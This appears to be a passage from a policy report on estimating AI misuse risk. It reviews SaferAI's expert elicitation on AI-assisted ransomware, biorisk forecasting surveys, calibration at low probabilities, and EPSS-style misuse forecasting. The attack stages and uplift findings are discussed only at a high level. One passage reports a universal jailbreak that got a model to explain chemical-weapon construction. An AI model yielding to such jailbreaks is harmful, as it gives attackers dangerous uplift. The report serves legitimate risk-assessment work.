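| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
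| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The researchers assume that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, so about 128 succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The expected harm is about $102 million a year.

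Fourth, the researchers choose two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators of AI ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid people to find. The researchers link each factor to one of the two benchmarks, sometimes loosely. For example, they link the size of the ransom to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files, but they doubt that ransom size is closely related to either benchmark.

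Fifth, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is in that range.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to approximate. The best BountyBench agent they knew of had found five of the 47 flaws, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st for difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as if it could find the 14 easiest flaws, though it had found only two of them.

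Sixth, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows the experts' uncertainty. Each run uses only one expert's ranges because an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one stage will probably expect the same at others.

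### How gains and errors multiply

Suppose an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the attack succeeds 0.6⁴ = 13.0% of the time. A ten-point improvement at every stage more than doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which testing one stage alone would not show.

Errors multiply in the same way. If experts say 60% for each stage when the truth is still 50%, they will overestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of two. Over nine stages, overestimating each probability by a fifth would inflate the result fivefold. Errors partly cancel out only if they go in opposite directions. In the ransomware baseline, multiplying all the low estimates gives a success rate of 0.1%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 43%. The estimates are very unlikely to all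 be that wrong in the same direction, but even a much smaller shared error would change the total a lot.

Splitting a question into many premises and multiplying their probabilities can also produce an answer that is too low. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* mentions this concern, called the "multi-stage fallacy". One reason is that forecasters may not fully account for the success of earlier stages when they estimate later ones.

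Suppose half of all companies have weak defences and attackers get through each of four stages there 90% of the time. At the other companies they get through each stage only 10% of the time. The average success rate at the first stage is 50%, and an expert who put 50% on every stage would get 6.3% for the whole attack. But attackers who have passed the first stage are mostly inside weakly defended companies, where they will probably pass the other stages too. The true success rate is

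(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 = 33%.

SaferAI's researchers tell experts to assume that the previous stage has succeeded. That is the right instruction, but an expert who follows it could still adjust their estimate too little.

### A pilot with five puzzles

In March 2025, SaferAI published a pilot study of a single stage of a cyber attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a gang that has used a targeted email to get into a large American company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

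The experts looked at five Cybench puzzles in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the gang's language model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make their estimates, discuss them and revise them.

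Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended the online workshop and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then removed the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder puzzles.

These experts thought the language models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else about the scenario changed, expected harm would then be 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline.

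The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of the width of that range came from disagreement between them. One group reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that malware development is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that writing more puzzles would not settle this, and recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

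The format could also have influenced the answers. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles kept getting harder. On the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after the group discussion. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may have felt pressure to conform as an outlier.

### Nine scenarios

The December 2025 study covered whole attacks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked only on the ransomware scenario described above. Each expert made estimates alone, discussed them in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), and then revised them alone. Each person made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The exercise took eight weeks and cost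 about $10,000.

Repeating this for every scenario would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers also prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. The comparison across scenarios depends on these simulated experts' answers.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 |
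|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Redirecting invoice payments through phishing | Up, by the largest factor |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Up |
| Organized gang | Flooding a bank or retailer with traffic | Up |
| Organized gang | Ransomware against a small company | Up |
| Organized gang | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
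| State-level group | Sabotage of a regional power company | Up |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a major power company | Up |
| Top state agency | Theft of weapons designs | Down |

The researchers also estimated that expected harm would be significantly higher if attackers had an AI model with perfect scores on both benchmarks instead of the AI of late 2025. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

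For ransomware against small companies, multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for each stage gives a rough chance of success per attempt of 6.4% without AI, 11% with the AI of late 2025, and 14% with an AI that scores perfectly. The most likely number of gangs rises from 10 to 12 to 18 across the same three cases. But the simulated experts' 90% range for the number of gangs using the AI of late 2025 is about 4 to 58, and their range for the chance of success at the stage of running malicious code is 10% to 92%.

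The two decreases probably say more about the method than about attackers. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled hackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. To fit some of its ranges, the study uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

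Suppose the baseline for the number of gangs is 10, with a range from 1 to 100 and a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the number to 12, with a range from 5 to 30, the mean falls to 13.8. AI would then appear to reduce the number of gangs in the simulation, even though the expert predicted an increase.

The researchers also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so the totals are estimates of the harm if safeguards fail completely. A developer deciding whether to release a model would also need to know the chance that attackers get past its safeguards. The researchers left this out because jailbreaks still worked on leading models. They also kept companies' defences fixed, which probably makes the increases too large.

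The study's estimates for late 2025 also predate models such as Astra, which OpenAI's experts used to break into a current browser. The estimates for a perfect scorer are probably more relevant now, but the human experts were least certain about those.

### Language models in place of experts

Both human experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

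If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low. But the human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The human results also included a few very high values, which pulled the mean above the middle half of the results.

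*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. Panels of five simulated experts estimated one AI agent's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the other agents' mean score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

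This shows that language models know a good deal about the relative abilities of AI agents. Removing the names of the agents and the benchmark lowered the correlation between estimates and real scores on Cybench from 0.97 to −0.22. These results are much weaker evidence that the models can estimate how many criminal gangs will try an attack, because there was no known answer to check those estimates against.

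Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both of SaferAI's expert studies with simulated panels, which agreed with the humans on most quantities. One persistent gap in the ransomware study arose because a question didn't make clear what the experts should take as given. When the researchers reworded it, the panels' estimates became consistent. An advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can rerun a study this way, which is harder with busy specialists. But the agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since humans and language models may share the same mistaken assumptions. The test was also not fully independent, because Fritz is an author of SaferAI's December study.

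### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's researchers compare their work to WASH-1400, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety. Regulators had earlier argued that even the worst accident would do no harm, because physical barriers would contain the radioactive material. In 1966, experts recognized that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely, which required estimating their probability.

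WASH-1400 was the first systematic attempt to estimate the probabilities of nuclear reactor accidents. When work began, one technical adviser wondered whether anyone should attempt it before knowing how. The published report drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected its findings.

Yet the study correctly found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed through such events. Probabilistic assessment later became the foundation of American nuclear regulation, which now includes a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

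The precedent supports SaferAI's decision to publish imperfect estimates, because critics could challenge specific assumptions in WASH-1400 and later researchers could improve them. But it isn't a reason to trust the first estimates of total risk. WASH-1400 was most useful as a guide to where accidents would come from.

SaferAI's comparable findings are still fragile. It reports that gaining higher privileges is a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for ransomware gangs without AI, and that the order reverses for gangs with the AI of late 2025. But in the published baseline, the most likely success rates are 70% for gaining privileges and 65% for moving between machines, which would make moving between machines the bigger obstacle even without AI. The reported order must therefore depend on how the researchers treat the wide ranges around those figures, so it is not a good reason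 for a company to move its security budget from one obstacle to the other.

### Narrow questions or the bottom line

In an online discussion of the method, a critic suggested skipping most of it and instead showing security experts everything known about a new AI model, then asking them directly how much annual damage to expect. The experts would still explain their reasoning, and could build their own risk models if that helped. They would also have much more information than two benchmark scores.

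The critic mainly objected that a fixed formula leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, criminals may launch many more of them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software.

In the baseline, 128 of 2,000 attempted attacks succeed each year. If AI doubled the success rate to 12.8% and nothing else changed, 256 would succeed. If the extra profit then attracted twice as many attempts, 512 would succeed. If companies then improved their defences until only 5% of attempts succeeded, the number would fall to 200. In this example, the responses of attackers and defenders change the number of successful attacks more than the direct effect of AI does.

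The critic slightly overstated the omission. SaferAI's experts estimate the number of gangs and attempts separately for each level of AI ability, and in the workshop they discussed whether gangs would want to attack more often or would fear attracting the police. But the formula doesn't link the number of attempts to the profit from an attack, or include any response from defenders.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier. They cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but acknowledged that these might not apply to AI risk. They also worried that people answering one broad question might imagine different attacks, so their answers could differ even if their beliefs did not. Defenders need to know which stage of an attack contributes most, and a single total would not show that. The researchers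 could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link.

The critic doubted that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine. The organizers then settle the most uncertain question themselves when they choose the formula, and the simulation's range of results doesn't include that uncertainty.

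The critic has the better argument about the total. SaferAI's researchers said they did not know whether the benefit of asking narrow questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. They have a stronger case for using their method to find weak points, since a defender who wants to know which stage of an attack AI helps most has to ask about each stage. They hope to check the detailed estimates against direct ones in future, but have so far lacked the time and money.

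### No check against real attacks yet

Comparing the two methods would show whether they agree, but not which is right. SaferAI plans to validate its risk models against data on real incidents but has not yet done so. In the December study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The ransomware baseline has had one rough check, against global ransom payments. The baseline implies that each ten-person gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. The researchers believe that roughly 3,000 people work in ransomware, and if all of them earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million.

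That is reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the baseline. The check also can't detect errors that cancel out. Gangs that made 400 attempts a year and succeeded 3.2% of the time would collect as much as gangs that made 200 and succeeded 6.4% of the time. And the check doesn't measure the effect of AI, which is what the experts were asked to estimate.

Checking that effect will be harder because losses vary so much from year to year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose by about half in 2024 and fell by nearly half in 2025. If AI had doubled the damage in one of those years, its effect would have been difficult to separate from everything else that changed. Victims also hide some attacks, and failed attempts often leave no public record.

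SaferAI could start by forecasting a range for a figure that others already track, such as total ransom payments in the following year. A second panel could forecast the same total directly. After several years, the results would begin to show which method came closer and whether each panel's ranges contained the true figure as often as the panel had claimed.

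## Forecasts of AI-aided epidemics

Forecasters of AI-aided epidemics have no record of past cases to start from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber specialists can consult decades of breach reports and catalogued flaws, while specialists in biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The biological specialists' estimates rest almost entirely on judgement, and outsiders can check them only indirectly.

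### The 2025 survey

The largest survey of expert opinion on this risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), which questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had doctorates.

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do and under further assumptions about safeguards.

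| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| By early 2026, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were jailbreak protection for AI models and a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. Superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities.

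These figures, unlike a tier, can be used in a cost-benefit calculation. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government could compare that reduction with the cost of screening DNA orders.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar estimate for a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians,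 with high uncertainty. But the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the report, so the two sets of estimates are not fully independent.

### Early on the test, late in the laboratory

The survey's forecast about a virology test was one of the few that anyone could check quickly. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 expert virologists. Most participants in the survey thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, the non-profit that later tested Astra, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

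Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

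A follow-up to the biology survey found an error in the opposite direction. It concerned the 2025 laboratory trial in which language models gave novices no significant benefit. The novices had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices would complete all three tasks.

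| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 virologists and the gap between the groups could be chance. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The forecasters were right that language models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the forecasters overestimated how much of that help would carry over to laboratory work.

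### From capability to harm

The error about the virology test does not by itself make the 1.5% wrong. A forecast of harm combines a forecast of capability with forecasts of what happens with and without it:

P(epidemic) = P(capability) × P(epidemic with it) + P(no capability) × P(epidemic without it)

Suppose an expert thought there was a 5% chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it did and 0.24% if it didn't. The overall forecast would be

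0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% = 0.3%.

The expert should raise the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% after learning that AI had already matched the virologists. The 0.3% would be five times too low by the expert's own reasoning, even if both conditional estimates were perfect.

Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, well below 1.5%. The event in question was slightly broader this time, since it also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so if anything the figure should have been higher. Some of the difference may be due to the different panel. But an expert who hears that AI will pass a hard virology test years early may also assume that it will be good at many other things, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. If AI then passes the test without those other abilities, the expert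 can reasonably stay well below 1.5%. A rule that treated passing the test as a fivefold increase in risk would have relied on a figure that forecasters no longer supported a few months later.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the follow-up, a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, 0.005% means 5 expected deaths a year and 1% means 1,000. The 2025 survey's charts show confidence intervals for the median, which would narrow with a larger panel even if the forecasters disagreed just as much.

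The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely. Their median forecast was 0.18%, but a quarter of them gave 0.01% or less and a quarter gave 0.725% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

### Calibration near zero

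Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within months. Good calibration on those questions does not show that events they put at 0.3% happen 0.3% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions. On 950 of them, the forecaster's probabilities lie between 5% and 95% and are perfectly calibrated. On the other 50, the forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to events whose true chance is 2%, understating the risk by a factor of 20. About one of those 50 events will happen, which could be mistaken for bad luck, and the error will worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.00002.

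*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows formally that forecasts can satisfy the usual definitions of calibration and still be unreliable about extreme events, so statisticians need separate tests for extremes. The paper applies its tests to weather forecasts, which have long records, but epidemics provide far less data. A decade without an epidemic has a 97% chance if the annual risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%, so observing such a decade would hardly help anyone choose between the two figures.

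According to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), forecasters have shown that they can refine probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%, but the usual scoring methods penalize them too little for ignoring unlikely disasters. For example, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. The same rule would score very well on epidemic forecasts until an epidemic occurred.

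Very low estimates have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.005%, but admits a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong and that the true figure is then 0.3%. The forecaster should report

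0.95 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 0.3% = 0.02%,

which is four times as high. About three quarters of it comes from the possibility of being wrong.

The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% under one format and 1 in 15 million under another. The formats differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds, and in the example probabilities they saw. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but thought it probably mattered less for experts and superforecasters. That seems likely, although even a much smaller effect could obscure the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger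 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Conditional and short-range questions

Researchers can't wait centuries for a track record, so they look for earlier events that bear on the forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that combine questions about long-run risks with short-run questions whose answers people can verify. Forecasters link the two with conditional forecasts, saying in advance how much a given short-run result would change their estimate of the long-run risk.

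Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the laboratory trial. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them.

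A repeat of the trial could therefore show whether 7% was a good forecast, and whether the forecasters changed their minds as much as they had said they would. It could not show whether 0.7% was right, because forecasters who updated exactly as promised could still be wrong about how often skilled novices start epidemics.

The actual 2025 results changed the forecasts modestly. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have just moved their estimates towards the group's.

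Some conditional forecasts will never be tested. If major economies do not require companies to screen DNA orders, nobody will learn whether 0.4% was a good estimate of the risk with screening, and if they do, nobody will see what would have happened without it. Even an epidemic in 2028 would leave the role of AI unclear, because the follow-up's definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents.

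Researchers can at least ask more of these questions by using language models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September on which leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes, including biological ones. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and they repeat their forecasts every week, which makes it easy to see which news moves the estimates. But the evidence that the best models are nearly as accurate as superforecasters comes from questions with known answers, so the same doubt about very low probabilities remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers it unresolved whether even human superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one step of a cyber attack.

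### Numbers or words

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether forecasts lose accuracy when people use words such as "very unlikely" instead of numbers such as 0.3%. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. It sorted the forecasts into categories like those intelligence analysts express in words, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

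| Categories | Median increase in error, all forecasters | Median increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies defined them in 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost the most because their confident forecasts were usually right. With three categories, a forecast of 2% becomes 16.7%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.028.

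So putting likelihoods into words makes forecasts less accurate, but with seven well-chosen categories the loss is very small on these questions. The result applies to verbal estimates of likelihood, which the EU's Code of Practice accepts from AI developers, but not to severity tiers such as High and Critical.

The small average loss is misleading for rare disasters. The lowest category in the 2015 scheme covers probabilities from 1% to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues put forecasts of 0% there too, so 0.3% and 1.5% would both fall into it. The fivefold increase that the biology experts predicted would then disappear, with hardly any effect on the Brier score.

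The tournament can't show whether forecasters can tell 0.3% from 1.5%, because they answered in whole percentages. It does offer some evidence about forecasts below about 14%. Replacing all of these with the midpoint, about 7%, worsened superforecasters' median score by 32%. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Fine distinctions near zero were useful when the best forecasters made them, but much less reliably so when others did.

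The geopolitical questions resemble the biological ones in that both concern complicated human behavior, and people have to answer them with judgement instead of a formula. Practice and an hour of training were associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference, so biologists could probably learn the skill. But participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before each question closed, and they could learn from hundreds of results. Someone forecasting an epidemic for 2028 gets one result after several years, almost certainly that no such epidemic occurred.

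## Whether the EPSS method can work for AI misuse

Unlike people who forecast epidemics, Empirical Security gets results every month, for the more than 318,000 software flaws that it scores with EPSS. If AI developers could build a similar model of misuse, they would have a likelihood to set beside the tier. The argument for trying has five premises:

1. Someone can define the misuse and observe whether it happens.
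2. There are enough cases, and enough of them end in misuse, to train a model and check it.
3. Future attackers will behave much as past attackers did.
4. Acting on a forecast does not greatly change whether the event happens.
5. Likelihood is what the people making the decision need to know.

EPSS meets all five tolerably well. AI misuse meets some of them, depending mostly on which event the forecaster picks.

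### Who sees the misuse

Many organizations besides the ones that supply data to EPSS watch for attacks on software, so one may catch an attack that another misses. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 79 sources that were each the first to report the exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of the year. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first for 70 flaws, and the US agency CISA was first for 19.

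Hardly anyone except the developer sees what people type into an AI service. One of the more detailed public records of misuse is Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 were used to move through a network the attacker had already entered.

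These records could serve as outcome labels, but they have large gaps. The 832 accounts are only the ones for which Anthropic had enough detail, and nobody can calculate a rate without a count of all accounts. The records also don't show whether the malware ever infected anyone. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, possibly because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at noticing the dangerous ones.

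Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with any developer. Public incident databases can't supply the missing records, because they depend largely on press reports, and reporters rarely learn which model a criminal used.

Jailbreak reports are mostly hidden as well. According to an AI Frontiers article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak, and their programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks require secrecy from researchers even after a fix. One of the article's authors emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with screenshots of the model explaining how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers may also have a reason to keep poor records. Legal scholars cited in the article warned that a written record of a risk could help someone sue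 the company for negligence.

EPSS also records only attempts, not damage, and it misses many of them. By that standard, a developer's log of attempted misuse is a good label, and its coverage of the developer's own service is probably more complete than any network sensor's. The obstacle is getting access to these logs. AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and publish their frequency, their severity and the time each developer took to fix them. Developers could send the clearinghouse a yes or no for each jailbreak without handing over any conversations. The first premise could therefore hold for attempted misuse of hosted models if developers cooperate, but it does not hold for the harm that follows.

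### Three hundred model-years

Suppose every AI model in public use has the same probability r of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n model-years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

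The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | Highest plausible annual rate per model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has reports on 78 models. If all 78 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the true yearly rate per model could still be as high as 3.8%, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take almost four years. If only the five most capable models could cause a catastrophe, ruling out 1% would take 60 years.

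Even a 1% annual chance of catastrophe per model would be alarming. If 78 models each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or 54%.

Real records provide weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests, because model-years are not independent. The same gang can try several models, and one jailbreak can work on many of them. A year without incidents on today's models is also weak evidence about how often better models will be misused. EPSS avoids these problems because its sensors record attempts on thousands of flaws every month.

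*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* defends numerical estimates even when there are no events to count, because they show how uncertain experts are and which premises they disagree on. That is a good argument for asking experts, as SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute do, but it doesn't support the EPSS method, whose advantage is that new outcomes are regularly used to correct the forecasting model. To get that advantage, a forecaster has to count something smaller and more frequent than catastrophes per AI model.

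### Attackers who do their own research

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods built for reactors and earthquakes fail for terrorism because terrorists investigate their options before choosing one. Cox also wrote the critique of risk matrices, so the argument is not a defence of severity grids.

In their main example, a terrorist can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare fully for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or prepare partly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the terrorist will choose B and recommends preparing only for B. But the terrorist may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. Brown and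 Cox's assumptions give these expected deaths:

| What the terrorist can find out first | Prepare for B only | Prepare partly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(The last row assumes that the terrorist picks A when both would work.) Preparing only for B is best if the terrorist learns nothing and much worse otherwise. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the terrorist can learn should choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means preparing for both, and the defender can decide this without assigning a single probability to each attack.

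Data on past attacks can also mislead about where the weak point is. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but elite attackers had mostly used A and ordinary attackers had mostly used B. The gap may therefore reflect the attackers' skill rather than a greater weakness to A.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
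| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups did better with B, so a defender who blocked A would push them towards their more effective method. An AI developer's misuse log could mislead in the same way if skilled gangs mostly asked for malware and beginners mostly asked for phishing emails. In a reply to supporters of the conventional method, Brown and Cox warned that having analysts take the attackers' knowledge into account can be "worse than useless" when attackers know things the analysts don't.

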